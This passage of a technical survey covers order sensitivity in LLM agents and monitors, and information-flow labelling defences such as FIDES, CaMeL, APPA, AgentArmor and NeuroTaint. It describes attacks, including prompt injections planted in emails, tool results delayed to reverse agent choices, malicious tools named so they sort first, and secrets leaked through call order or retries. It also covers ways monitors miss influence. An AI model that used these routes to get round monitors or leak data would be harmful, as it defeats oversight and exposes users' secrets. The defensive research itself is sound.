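Bounite and Iklassov tested a larger set of decisions, using 98 tool calls that agents had proposed in simulated customer-service conversations. They asked seven models to allow each call, block it or refer it to a person. Each model received a structured file with the policy, the conversation and the proposed call. The researchers presented the parts of the file in a standard order and in ten random orders (eight for one model and six for another), without changing the content. The model made each decision in a separate request, so no earlier decision could affect the result.

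For six of the models, changing the order changed the decision on 17% to 91% of the proposals, while repeating an identical file changed it on at most 4 of 97. The seventh model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was the most stable, with 7 of 98, although it was tested on fewer orders. These figures count a proposal if any order produced a different decision, so they tend to rise with the number of orders tried. For a monitor that would swap two particular items, the rate at which two random orders lead to different decisions is more informative. That rate ranged from 3% to 47% of proposals, depending on the model, while two identical files led to different decisions in at most 2.8% of comparisons.

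The three most stable models changed their decisions on few proposals, but always between allowing the action and blocking it. The less stable models mostly switched between allowing the action and asking a person, although one of them also often switched between allowing and blocking. Of the proposals that each of the six models in the main study did not allow in the standard order, 71% to 86% were allowed in at least one random order. The most stable of the six had only five such proposals and allowed four of them, so its percentage is very rough.

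A language-model monitor may have the same problem when it receives the same log in two equivalent orders. The experiment did not test exactly this case, because it moved only the parts of the file and kept the turns of each conversation in sequence. A policy and a conversation are also different kinds of material, so swapping them may matter more than swapping two file reads. The proposals came without correct answers, so the figures measure consistency, not accuracy.

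### Effects on the next tool call

Order can also determine which tool call comes next. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) gave three models a list of a customer's orders or flight reservations, either as the system returned it or reversed, and tracked which record the agent opened first. Both lists contained the same records, and the agent could read them in either order without changing the business data. Reversing the list lowered the share of runs in which the agent started with the record originally at the top by 63.3 to 98.3 percentage points. For GPT-5.6 Luna on retail tasks, the share fell from 96.7% to 0%.

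This concerns the order of records within one tool result, not the order of several results. Starting at the top of a list is a harmless habit, but for a monitor it means that two environment-independent reads can fail the probability condition for a swap because of the order in which an earlier result happened to list the records.

The effect nearly disappeared when the agent had a plan that named the record to open first. Changing which record the plan prioritized shifted the choice by 96.7 to 100 points in either list order. So the same model can be sensitive to order in one context and almost unaffected by it in another. ChronosAttack's general instruction to disregard arrival position did not reduce the order effect to this extent. The plan may have worked because it had already settled which record to open.

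Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether the order of search results changes an agent's final answer. They had ten models search small collections of fictional documents. The first page of results always held the same three documents, one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral. Putting the wrong document above the right one made nine of the models more likely to adopt the wrong answer, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. Missing responses left the direction of the effect uncertain for the tenth. When the researchers instead supplied all the evidence in full and removed the search tool, they detected an order effect in only one model.

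The difference suggests that much of the effect came from decisions made along the way. An agent had three tool calls for searching and opening documents, and the order of the page could influence how it used them. When it did, the two orders led to logs with different events, so rearranging one log could not produce the other. With the wrong document on top, Claude Opus 5 opened the right one in 58 of 200 runs. It never adopted the wrong answer in those 58, but did so in 43% of the others. MiniMax M2.5, however, adopted the wrong answer in 66% of the runs in which it had opened the right document.

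Xiao and Yu caution that the two conditions differ in more than the presence of search. The full-evidence version replaced nine-word snippets with whole documents and shuffled the documents after the first one. The result also seems hard to reconcile with Claude's complete reversal in ChronosAttack, where every tool result was also in the prompt. The difference may come from how evenly the evidence was balanced. In Xiao and Yu's printed example, three documents support the right answer and two support the wrong one, so a model can find the right answer by counting. ChronosAttack's tasks had no such majority, so the model had to weigh competing considerations.

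### Holding results until all have arrived

Software can hold every result of a turn until the last one is ready, which prevents the agent from making decisions between deliveries. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) compared this with delivering results one at a time, using 200 tasks in which a main agent handed parts of the work to other agents. Average success across nine models was 29.7% when the results came together and 26.0% when they came separately, and every model did worse with separate delivery. In one run with separate delivery, the main agent gave its final answer while a plan it needed was still in another agent's workspace. Holding the results prevents this mistake. However, the comparison did not isolate the effect of timing, because the other agents ran again for each form of delivery and could return different work.

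Holding results does not by itself fix their order in the text, so Vashagh also put them in a standard order. The model then received the same text however the results had arrived. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude did not choose A in any of their 15 runs per task. Gemini chose A every time, as it had in control runs where all the results arrived together.

The attacker no longer controls the order, but the developer still has to choose one. Claude avoided A in the backup task because the standard order was the natural one. The single-call runs suggest that Claude would have chosen A every time if the developer had standardised on the other order, and the log would look consistent in both cases.

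Even a neutral-looking rule for ordering a list can favour some items over others. Bounite and Iklassov found an example in Agent Security Bench, a set of tests in which an attacker adds a malicious tool to an agent's list of tools. The attackers' tools have names such as DiagnosisManipulation, while the ordinary tools have lower-case names. Computers usually sort capital letters before lower-case ones, so sorting the list by name puts the attacker's tool first. Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 48.2% of cases with the list sorted this way and in 29.5% with it reversed. Sorting results by tool name could create the same weakness.

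Their alternative is to shuffle the items with a secret key, so that the order depends only on the key and the content. The people who supply the items then can't choose their positions or gain an advantage from how they name them. The model remains as sensitive to order as before. Switching between two keys changed 13.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts on average, about as many as switching between two random seeds did under the benchmark's original ordering (14.2%).

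Holding results also slows the agent, which has to wait for the slowest call. A time limit keeps a call that never finishes from blocking the agent, but it lets timing affect the decision again. If an attacker can delay a result past the limit, the agent decides without it, which is closer to removing the result than to reordering it. The software in Zeng and colleagues' experiment has such a limit and logs each time it releases a result because the limit has passed. A monitor needs that log entry to know whether a batch was complete.

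### Voting over the possible orders

A developer who does not want a decision to depend on the order of the results can run the model on every order. Vashagh did this with the six orders of three results, accepting a candidate only if it won at least four votes and abstaining otherwise. If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, the order in which the results arrived doesn't affect the final decision, because the procedure counts every order, even though the model itself is still sensitive to order.

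The vote can also show that a fixed order gave an unrepresentative answer. In the shipping task, Gemini chose A in every run with the standard order. With six orders, another candidate won in eight of ten trials, and none got four votes in the other two. In all ten trials of the backup task, Claude split three to three between two candidates, so the procedure abstained each time, whereas a developer using one fixed order would have seen a confident and repeatable choice.

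Testing every order takes 6 model calls for three results, 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. Bounite and Iklassov therefore sampled three keyed orders and required all three decisions to agree. Two evaluations under this rule contradicted each other on at most 2% of proposals, compared with 3% to 47% for single answers. However, the three most stable models abstained on 5% to 11% of proposals and the other four on 38% to 65%. Accepting two votes out of three cut abstentions to 1% or less for the stable models, while contradictions stayed between 2% and 5%. The keys have to stay the same when someone resubmits a request, because otherwise that person could keep resubmitting it until a favourable set of orders came up.

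A model can make the same mistake in every order, so agreement does not make a decision correct. Voting is also easiest when the answer is one of a few named options. Six drafts of a message to a supplier would seldom match word for word, so someone would have to decide which differences matter. Each vote also settles only one decision. The agent then continues from a context that holds the results in some particular order, so its next decision needs either another vote or a fixed sequence.

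## Counting everything in the context as an influence

A monitor that reads a finished log can assume that each output depends on everything that was in the context when the model produced it. It cannot rerun every decision to find out which results mattered, or whether their order did. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), this assumption is the only one currently available, because tracing data more precisely through a language model is still an open problem.

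Security engineers apply the assumption by labeling data. Software attaches a label such as "secret" or "untrusted" to data and copies it to anything made from that data. The monitor then has to track only which labels reached a decision, not which results did.

### How FIDES joins labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) arranges labels on scales from less to more restrictive. "Public" is below "secret" on the confidentiality scale, and "trusted" is below "untrusted" on the integrity scale. When software combines data with different labels, the output takes their join, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them. Public data combined with secret data is therefore secret. A label can also list the people who may read the data, and the join then contains only the people who are on every list.

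Their system, FIDES, builds on a basic planner, the part of the agent's software that decides what to do with each new message. The basic planner keeps one label for the whole conversation history:

1. A message arrives from the user, the model or a tool. The planner appends it to the history and joins its label to the history's label.
2. The software sends the history to the model, and the response takes the history's label.
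3. If the response is a tool call, the call and all its arguments take the label of the response.
4. The software checks the labelled call against a policy and runs it only if it passes.
5. The result takes the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data that the tool read. The loop then returns to step 1.

Suppose that in the supplier report salaries.csv is secret, everything else is public, and the policy allows only public text in messages to outsiders. In the order a, b, c, the history is public until the salaries arrive, and then it becomes secret. Every later output is also secret, including the message, so the software refuses to send it even if it contains only a greeting. In the order b, a, c, the history is already secret when the model requests prices.csv, so by step 5 the price list comes back marked secret too, although it was public in the other order.

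Applied to all six orders, the check gives the same verdicts as the company's rule, so a monitor that cares only about its outcome can again treat b and c as the only dependent pair. If the price list came from the supplier and the company marks it as untrusted, a second policy can require that only trusted decisions send messages. The check then allows only cab and cba, and a and c become dependent as well. (These classes follow from the algorithm. Costa and colleagues do not discuss swapping.)

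### What labels leave out

The join does not record the order in which results arrive. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that also labels an agent's history, proves that the label after any series of results is the starting label combined with the labels of all the results. Swapping two results therefore never changes the next decision's label. The delays in ChronosAttack would have left that label unchanged, even though they reversed some of the models' choices. Labels show which kinds of data could have affected a decision, but not what the effect was.

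Kravchenko and colleagues also prove that the label can change only a limited number of times. Each change removes a permitted reader or lowers the level of trust, so with ten possible readers and two levels of trust, the label can change at most 11 times, however long the run. These changes would divide a log of several hundred calls into at most 12 stretches, and swapping calls within a stretch would not change any label.

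At the other extreme, a developer could give each result its own label and join labels by collecting them into a set. Each decision's label would then list every result the decision was exposed to, which restores the total order of the simple agent loop. How much order a monitor keeps therefore depends on how fine the labels are.

Rules about the order of actions need a separate record. APPA keeps a log of completed effects so that it can require, for example, an approval before a payment. It also predicts the label that a call would produce, because a single tool can both read and send. One of its test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in the same call. If the software checked only the label from before the call, it would detect the secret only after the tool had sent the email.

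Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking satisfies explicit secrecy, meaning that for any fixed sequence of steps, changing the secret data cannot change the public data that those steps write. The guarantee does not cover the choice of sequence, so the order of steps can still leak secrets. Suppose the assistant has read the salaries and opens prices.csv before contracts.csv if the highest salary is above 4,000, and after it otherwise. Anyone who can observe the two calls learns something about the highest salary from their order. Both calls have the same label in either order, so a monitor that treated the orders as equivalent because the labels match would discard the only sign of the leak. Costa and colleagues accept this kind of leak because preventing it would more or less mean banning every tool that writes public data once the agent has used a tool that reads secrets.

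### Conversations in the LLMbda calculus

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, aim for the stronger guarantee. Their LLMbda calculus is a small programming language for agents, based on the lambda calculus, a minimal language made of functions. A running program has a conversation as its state, which is a list of messages with one label for the whole list. Four operations use it:

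- **send** adds a prompt to the conversation and joins the prompt's label to the conversation's label.
- **recv** samples a response from the model, given the whole conversation, and adds it. The response can be a plain value or code, and whatever it produces carries at least the conversation's label.
- **fork** runs part of the program on a copy of the conversation, then restores the original and returns only the resulting value.
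- **clear** replaces the conversation with an empty one.

The language also tracks a program-counter label, which marks the data that determined whether the program reached its current point. If a program sends a public greeting only when a salary is high, the greeting's text is public but the program-counter label is secret. The program may change the conversation only if the conversation's label is at least as restrictive as the program-counter label.

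Garby and colleagues show why with a program that first asks the model to remember that x is false. The program then tells the model to set x to true if a secret value is true, and finally asks for x. Without the rule, the conversation would stay public whenever the secret was false, and the answer would reveal the secret. The interpreter stops the run when the program tries to send the prompt that depends on the secret.

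### The noninterference theorem

According to the theorem about this language, someone who can see only data with certain labels learns nothing from that data about data with other labels, except what they can infer from whether the program finishes. The theorem holds for every program in the language, including agents whose model writes and runs code.

The exact statement uses an observer at level m, who sees a value if its label is at or below m. Two starting points are indistinguishable at level m, written ∼ₘ, if they differ only in parts that this observer cannot see. For a conversation C, a program e and a program-counter label pc, let ⟦pc ⊢ C, e⟧ₘ be the probabilities of each result the observer might see at the end. These can add up to less than one, and the rest is the probability that the program does not finish because it runs forever or a check stops it.

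Two sets of probabilities μ and ν are compatible, written μ ⌣ ν, if there is a third set ω that adds up to at most one and satisfies μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every possible observation q. The theorem states that for every m,

C₀ ∼ₘ C₁ and e₀ ∼ₘ e₁ ⟹ ⟦pc ⊢ C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦pc ⊢ C₁, e₁⟧ₘ

Suppose an agent reads the salaries and publicly answers "yes" or "no". With one version of the salaries, it gives each answer half the time. With another, it answers "yes" half the time and otherwise never finishes. The theorem allows this, since the first set of probabilities can serve as ω. But suppose the agent always finishes, and answers "yes" with probability 0.9 for one version and 0.1 for the other. Then ω would have to be at least 0.9 for each answer, or 1.8 in total, which is more than 1, so the theorem excludes this agent.

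Garby and colleagues call the property termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. "Probabilistic" means that it compares how often each outcome occurs, so the theorem cannot show that a particular run would have come out the same with different secrets. The theorem also assumes that the model is a fixed source of random responses that depend only on the conversation. A service that carried anything over from one request to the next would break that assumption.

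"Termination-insensitive" means that secrets may affect whether the program finishes. The resulting statistical distance between the two sets of probabilities (half the sum of their differences) can be at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. In the permitted example, the distance and the average are both 0.25. If the program always finishes, the two sets must be identical.

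This concession matters when collecting logs. If a monitor received only finished runs of the permitted agent, half of them would contain "yes" with the first version of the salaries, and all of them would with the second. The logs would reveal the secret even though the theorem holds, so the collection should also include runs that stopped at a policy check.

The proof uses a second way of running programs, which replaces any part of the computation with an empty value as soon as its label exceeds what the observer can see. This version never reads the hidden data, so it behaves identically for both starting points, and it finishes at least as often as the original. Its probabilities therefore serve as ω for both. Garby and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The interpreter they verified is also the software that calls the model.

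A monitor can use the theorem instead of some reruns to rule out influence by a result's contents. If the result is secret and a later decision is public, changing the contents cannot change the probabilities of that decision, apart from the chance that the program never reaches it. The two actions may still conflict in the environment.

### Forked and cleared conversations

A program can use **fork** to make two queries independent by construction. In one example, Garby and colleagues give a model detailed instructions for extracting British postcodes and then ask it about three addresses, each in its own fork. Each query's context includes the instructions but not the other queries or their answers.

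Let h be the instructions, q₁ and q₂ two queries, and r₁ and r₂ the responses. In one continuing conversation, the probability of the responses is

P(r₁ | h, q₁) · P(r₂ | h, q₁, r₁, q₂)

and with forks it is

P(r₁ | h, q₁) · P(r₂ | h, q₂)

The second product is the same in either order, and the conversation afterwards is h in both cases. So forked queries meet both conditions for swapping two steps, however sensitive the model is to order. The derivation assumes that the program does not use r₁ to write q₂ and that any tools the forks call are environment independent.

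A forked query returns a value to the program, and the value keeps its label. The main conversation doesn't change until the program sends that value to the model. Every later decision then depends on it. If the program sends several results in the order they arrive, differences in timing can again affect the next decision. The postcode program avoids this by giving each answer a fixed place in a list.

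APPA offers the same kind of separation to ordinary agents. A child branch starts with a copy of the parent's conversation and label, because a child that started with a clean label could pass on secrets from the copied text as if they were public. Whatever the child reads changes only its own label. If the software discards the branch, the parent's conversation and label stay as they were. If the child returns a value, its label joins the parent's. Discarding the branch doesn't remove files the child wrote or recall emails it sent, so the monitor still has to run the environment test.

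A fork gives the child access to the parent's conversation unless the program clears the conversation inside the fork. Garby and colleagues call forking and then clearing "quarantine". In their example, a quarantined model reads an untrusted email and returns a category, which the agent uses as the subject line of its reply. The category is untrusted because it came from the email, so the program has to declare it trusted with an operation called **endorse**.

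The justification is that a choice among n categories carries at most log₂ n bits, but that limit applies to each answer separately. With 16 categories, an answer carries up to four bits, so four answers are enough to encode any four-digit salary. In APPA, a child can return a value from a short fixed list, and Kravchenko and colleagues likewise warn that the list limits the size of the channel but does not close it.

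Endorsing a value removes a dependence from the labels, but the agent's behaviour still depends on that value, so a monitor needs to see each endorsement in the log. Endorsement can weaken only the guarantee about trust. A second theorem shows that the secrecy guarantee holds whatever a program endorses as trusted and whatever an attacker puts in the untrusted inputs.

### When almost everything becomes dependent

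The main objection to the cautious rule is that labels only accumulate. An agent that has read one web page and one confidential file is labelled untrusted and secret for the rest of the run. This is known as "label creep", a term used in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024).

Costa and colleagues measured the resulting loss in task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it.

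| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic planner, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

For the basic planner, the checks blocked more than half of the banking work, all of it harmless. In many of those tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it, but reading the file makes the history untrusted, which bars the agent from moving money. A monitor that applied the same rule to logs would flag most of these runs. The checks blocked no travel work because the travel policies allow most tools in an untrusted context, so the amount of harmless work blocked depends on the rule as well as on the labels.

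In return, the checks stopped every attempt to plant instructions in the data, not counting cases that Costa and colleagues removed because the benchmark had misjudged them. Without the checks, 152 such attempts succeeded against the basic planner.

### Keeping data out of the main context

FIDES reduces this problem by keeping restrictive data out of the context. When part of a result has a more restrictive label than the history, the planner stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so the history's label does not change. The model can still use the name as an argument, and the software fills in the contents, with their label, just before the call. In the supplier report, the assistant could read salaries.csv and then decide to write to the supplier without having seen any salaries. The policy check would refuse the message only if the assistant had put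 the variable in it.

If the agent needs to know something about the hidden data, it can have a quarantined model read the variable and answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The label then also records the format, so a policy can accept a single yes or no from an untrusted source while refusing free text.

The table shows that hiding lowers task completion even without policy checks. FIDES completed 65.0% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for the basic planner, partly because GPT-4o confused variable names. OpenAI's o1, a later model, raised FIDES from 41% to 68% on travel tasks with the checks on, so some of this loss came from the model, not the method. Hiding can also change what an agent decides. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It could see the amounts but not the descriptions, so it judged a large payment suspicious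 and changed the password without reading the description. The change violated no policy, because no untrusted text had entered the context.

CaMeL, a defence that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates the roles more strictly. A privileged model writes a program from the user's request and never reads untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads that data and returns values but cannot call tools. Most dependences between calls appear in the program as variables that one call fills and another uses, or as conditions that determine whether a call runs.

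Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking of those dependences. In the first, a variable starts as true and is labeled public, and the program sets it to false only if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that line, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. So an action that did not happen can carry information, and a log of actions does not list it. The second leak is in the code that retries a failed program. Each attempt starts with clean labels even though it depends on errors from the previous attempt, so an attacker could extract a secret one bit at a time through repeated failures.

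They also reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, it completed 66.7% without policy checks and 37.5% with them. With MiMo-v2.5, the figures were 70.8% and 37.5%. So using a newer model does not by itself stop cautious labels from lowering the completion rate.

Their own agent, written in the LLMbda calculus, completed 75% of the tasks with GPT-5.2 and 64.6% with MiMo-v2.5 while enforcing its labels throughout. But it applies only some of CaMeL's policies and may endorse untrusted data in its programs. Without endorsement, the completion rate with MiMo-v2.5 fell to 54.2%. With so few tasks, the margins of error are around 20 points or more, so these figures are too imprecise for a close ranking of the systems.

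The clearest evidence for separate contexts comes from Kravchenko and colleagues, who tested an agent with and without them. On 20 simulated corporate tasks, APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of runs. Without child branches, which let the agent read something without adding it to the main context, it completed 56.5%, about a third fewer. Without the remedies that APPA suggests when it blocks a call, it completed 35%. No attack succeeded in any of the three versions.

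### Regenerating an answer from fewer messages

Siddiqui and colleagues leave the context whole at first and test afterwards which labels the answer needs. Let y be an answer that a model gave to a prompt x with a set of documents C in its context. For each less restrictive label L′, they keep only the documents at or below that label, written C|L′, and measure how much worse the model predicts the same answer. The label L′ passes if

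U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C|L′) ≤ λ

where λ is a chosen tolerance and U is the negative of perplexity, a standard measure of how surprising a text is to a model. The search starts from the label of the full context and moves down while labels keep passing. The model then writes a new answer from the smaller context, and the software returns the new answer with the less restrictive label.

The protection depends on the model writing the answer again without the salaries. Suppose every word of a ten-word message has probability 0.8, except that removing the salaries lowers the probability of "4,200" to 0.001. Perplexity rises from 1.25 to about 2.44, which is more than a tolerance of 0.1 allows. In a 100-word message, the same change raises perplexity only to about 1.34, which is within the tolerance, so the test misses the influence. This mistake does little harm if the model writes the message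 again without the salaries, because it cannot copy a number it does not have. A monitor that only applied the test to a finished log would classify the original message as independent of the salaries even though it contained one.

In a test with agent conversations, the method gave a less restrictive label than the baseline in more than 85% of cases. The baseline asked the model to predict the label. Across three datasets, the method found the exact label in at least 75% of cases. It is guaranteed to find every minimal label if adding documents never makes the model's prediction worse, but Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes does. They also treat the context as an unordered set, so their definition leaves out the order effects that other researchers have measured.

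Costa and colleagues say this approach is compatible with FIDES, but they did not include it. The approach suits an agent that is still running and can replace its answer. To narrow the labels in a finished log, a monitor would need other evidence, such as text that an action reused from a result, or a rerun with a result or plan removed.

### Contexts that the software has edited

The cautious rule is simplest when a context only grows, but in long runs software also shortens it. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods. Codex and Gemini CLI replace the history with a model-written summary. Claude Code can first shrink large tool outputs and OpenCode can remove old ones, and both fall back on summaries. Other tools keep only the latest messages, or the parts that score highest on some measure of importance.

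A model call produces each summary by reading everything the summary will replace, so the summary's label is the join of the labels on everything the call read. If the salaries were in the history, the summary is labeled secret even if it contains only the sentence "I have reviewed the supplier's files". Each later summary builds on the previous one and keeps its label. Every earlier result therefore counts as an input to every later decision through the summaries.

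The cautious rule of counting everything in the context as an influence can greatly overstate the effect of any single result. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items into a context, had Anthropic's compaction service shorten it and told the service that the only later questions would be whether a given item had been present. The answers were little better than guesses, although a Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, did much better in the same amount of space. A control experiment showed that the compaction caused the errors. The presence of most items in the original context therefore made little difference to the answers, but the rule counts all 15,000 as inputs. A summary's length limits the total information that can pass through it, but not which items that information is about.

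Truncation removes messages without rewriting them. The model can no longer read the removed messages, but its own earlier outputs may remain. Suppose the assistant reads the salaries, writes "I will offer 4,200" in its notes, and the software then deletes the file's contents from the context. The message to the supplier can still contain a salary. The cautious rule treats the note as secret because the model wrote it from a secret history, so the secret label remains for as long as the note does.

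If the software stores a label for each message, it can recompute the history's label from what remains after deleting a result. This is safe only if nothing written after the deleted result remains and the result did not affect the program in another way, such as by deciding which branch it took. **Clear** in the LLMbda calculus follows this logic. The new conversation starts with the program-counter label, and values the program has kept elsewhere retain their own labels. The basic planner in FIDES and the main conversation in APPA each have a single running label, which cannot go down.

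The method of choosing what to delete matters too. Dropping the oldest messages depends on their positions and lengths. If passages are instead ranked by importance, the ranking depends on the content of all of them, so the choice of what to keep can reveal something about what was dropped. A monitor following the cautious rule would have to treat the selected text like a summary.

An agent can also recover archived text. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes VISTA, which lets an agent move blocks of its context to external storage. A short summary and a handle with the storage path stay in the prompt, and the agent can later read back all or part of the exact text with an ordinary file operation. Until then, the agent is exposed to the summary but not to the full text. Exposure to a result can therefore stop and later resume, so a monitor has to determine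 for each decision whether the agent is exposed to it.

In the log, the recovery looks like the agent opening a new file. Unless the archive has kept the label, the salaries would come back as public data. *SPA* (2026), a system that checks an agent's plan before running it, stores the label with the data and restores it when a later request retrieves them. (Retrieval from a memory that several agents share raises the same problem.)

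VISTA can also produce the opposite error. If a new tool result does not fit in the remaining space, the software rejects it and gives the agent a short notice, so the agent never receives the contents even though the tool has run. A monitor that treated every returned result as part of the context would count an exposure that did not happen.

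## Working out from the log which results an action used

The cautious rule makes an action depend on every result in the context. A monitor can record fewer dependences by keeping only those for which the log holds some evidence. The simplest evidence is copied content, which is material from a result that reappears in a later action, word for word or reworded. But a result can also influence an action without any of its text appearing there, as when a policy document leads an agent to pick one tool over another. A monitor that detects only copied content treats such an action as independent of the result that influenced it, and so allows a swap that it should refuse.

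### Copied values

Kashmira, Dantanarayana and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTRENDER*, track copied values for a practical reason. Their system decides which earlier tool results to keep in a limited context, and it favours results whose values the agent has already reused. It finds them in four steps:

1. Split each tool result at spaces, commas, colons, slashes, brackets and quotation marks.
2. Keep the pieces that have at least six characters and contain a digit, capital letter, underscore, hyphen or full stop. Drop ordinary capitalised words.
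3. Look for exactly the same piece in later model outputs and tool calls.
4. Draw an edge to each such use from the first tool result that contained the piece.

These rules work for identifiers such as C142XYZ, but they would miss the salary in the message to the supplier, because "4,200" splits at the comma into "4" and "200", which are both too short. In Kashmira and colleagues' own example, an agent looks up three roommates and uses their names to work out that a dinner bill splits four ways. The names produce no edge, because two are too short and the third is an ordinary capitalised word.

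The fourth step causes a different problem for a monitor that wants to reorder events. Suppose prices.csv and salaries.csv both contain the cost-centre code CC-1042, and the message (c) quotes it. If the assistant read the prices (a) before the salaries (b), the rule links only the prices to the message. The monitor may then move the salary read past the message, or swap the two reads. But if it swaps the reads and applies the rule again, the edge runs from the salaries to the message, and the prices are free to move. The two orders count as equivalent, yet they have different dependences. Linking the message to every earlier result that contains the code would remove this inconsistency. (This follows from the matching rule. The system itself never reorders a log.)

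The first result that contains a value may not be its source. If the user's request mentions CC-1042 and a file then repeats it, the rule identifies the file as the source. Kashmira and colleagues state that their edges do not establish a value's original source or a causal dependence.

The edges are good predictors of which results an agent will need again. In recorded GPT-4.1 runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone and web applications, selecting results by age and relevance kept 61.6% of those that the agent reused later. Adding past reuse as a criterion raised this to 87.2%. But the test counts only exact repeats of the same kind of identifier, so it shows only that an agent is more likely to copy from results it has copied from before.

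In a finding more relevant to a monitor, agents with only 6,000 tokens of selected history completed slightly more work than agents with the full history in seven of nine comparisons, and slightly less in the other two. Most of a full context therefore seems to matter little to whether a task succeeds, although individual decisions may still have differed.

### Edges drawn by a model that reads the log

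A language model can recognise uses that exact matching misses. *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a model the instructions, the earlier results and the agent's written reasoning, and asks it which of these contributed to each tool call. It records the answers as two kinds of edge. A control edge runs to the tool's name and shows what led the agent to choose that tool. A data edge runs to one of the tool's arguments and shows where the argument's value came from.

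In AgentArmor's worked example, a user asks an agent to find emails from Alex. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to pay Alex ten dollars, and the agent tries to make the payment. The model links the search to the user's request, and links the choice of payment tool, the recipient and the amount to the email. AgentArmor passes security labels only along these links, so it treats the payment as untrusted and blocks it. A later call that depended only on the user's request would stay trusted, but it would become untrusted if the system combined labels from the whole history.

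Because control edges need no shared text, this method can in principle detect steered choices. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to reschedule a pickup if a flight is more than two hours late and confirm it otherwise. The flight status then determines which tool the agent calls, even if the call doesn't mention the delay. The system also uses a registry of side effects, which records, for example, that cloning a code repository creates a local folder. The registry supplies some of the environmental dependences that a log leaves out.

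On AgentDojo, AgentArmor reduced the share of successful attacks from 41% to 3%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell only from 73% to 72%. These figures don't measure how many of the edges are right. A system can block a payment after linking it to the wrong email, and a missing edge between two harmless calls doesn't affect either figure, although it would matter for a monitor that reorders the calls. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully guarantee that the model reasons correctly about dependences.

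The judging model might also draw different edges if the same results came in a different order, since order changed the decisions of the models that Bounite and Iklassov tested. A monitor could reduce this risk by reordering the log several times, building a graph from each version, and keeping every edge that appears in any of the graphs.

### Testing for a steered choice

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, combine text matching with a direct question about steering. Their system, NeuroTaint, works from a list of sources (tools that may return untrusted content) and sinks (tools that can do damage, such as sending email or running code). It records how content moves from sources through the context and through stored memories, and it keeps these records between sessions. When the agent calls a sink, NeuroTaint compares the call's arguments with every source that could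 have reached it, using four tests in turn:

- whether a unique marker, which NeuroTaint had added to the source's result, appears in the arguments;
- whether the two texts share a long enough sequence, equal to at least 15% of the shorter text;
- whether a model that turns sentences into vectors rates the two texts as similar in meaning;
- whether any short passage of the source is similar in meaning to the arguments.

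The second test would link "Would 4,200 be acceptable?" to the salaries even if they shared only the figure, because the figure makes up 5 of the message's 26 characters, or about 19%. In a 200-character message, the figure would be only 2.5% of the text, so the link would depend on the tests of meaning.

If all four tests fail, NeuroTaint checks whether the source's result steered the agent's choice. A language model receives the agent's history and a second version in which a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", replaces that result. NeuroTaint draws an edge if the model predicts that the agent would no longer make the same call. In one example, an email contains an instruction to forward all mail to a certain address. The forwarded messages contain nothing from that email, so only this last check can connect them to it.

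Cai and colleagues evaluated NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios they built across 20 agent toolkits. NeuroTaint reached an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a baseline modelled on FIDES. The table groups their counts by kind of scenario.

| Scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Source affects the sink* | | | |
| Text copied exactly or nearly so | 60 | 60 | 45 |
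| Text reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Text carried between sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Choice steered without copying | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Other | 28 | 27 | 10 |
| *Source does not affect the sink* | | | |
| Same topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Content the model could know anyway | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Other | 180 | 1 | 94 |

The baseline is weak. Flagging all 400 scenarios would have given an F1 score of 0.667, better than the baseline's 0.522. The baseline also missed 23 of the 40 steered choices. The basic planner that Costa and colleagues describe would have caught such cases within one conversation, because it labels every output that follows an untrusted result. So the comparison does not show that NeuroTaint finds more dependences than this cautious rule. NeuroTaint's advantage over the rule is that it leaves 184 of the 200 harmless scenarios unflagged.

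NeuroTaint also wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the source and the sink only shared a topic. A message about steel prices resembles a list of steel prices whether its content came from the list or from the user's instructions. For a monitor that reorders events, these false alarms only keep two orders apart unnecessarily. The 13 missed influences are more serious, because they would make the monitor merge orders that it should distinguish.

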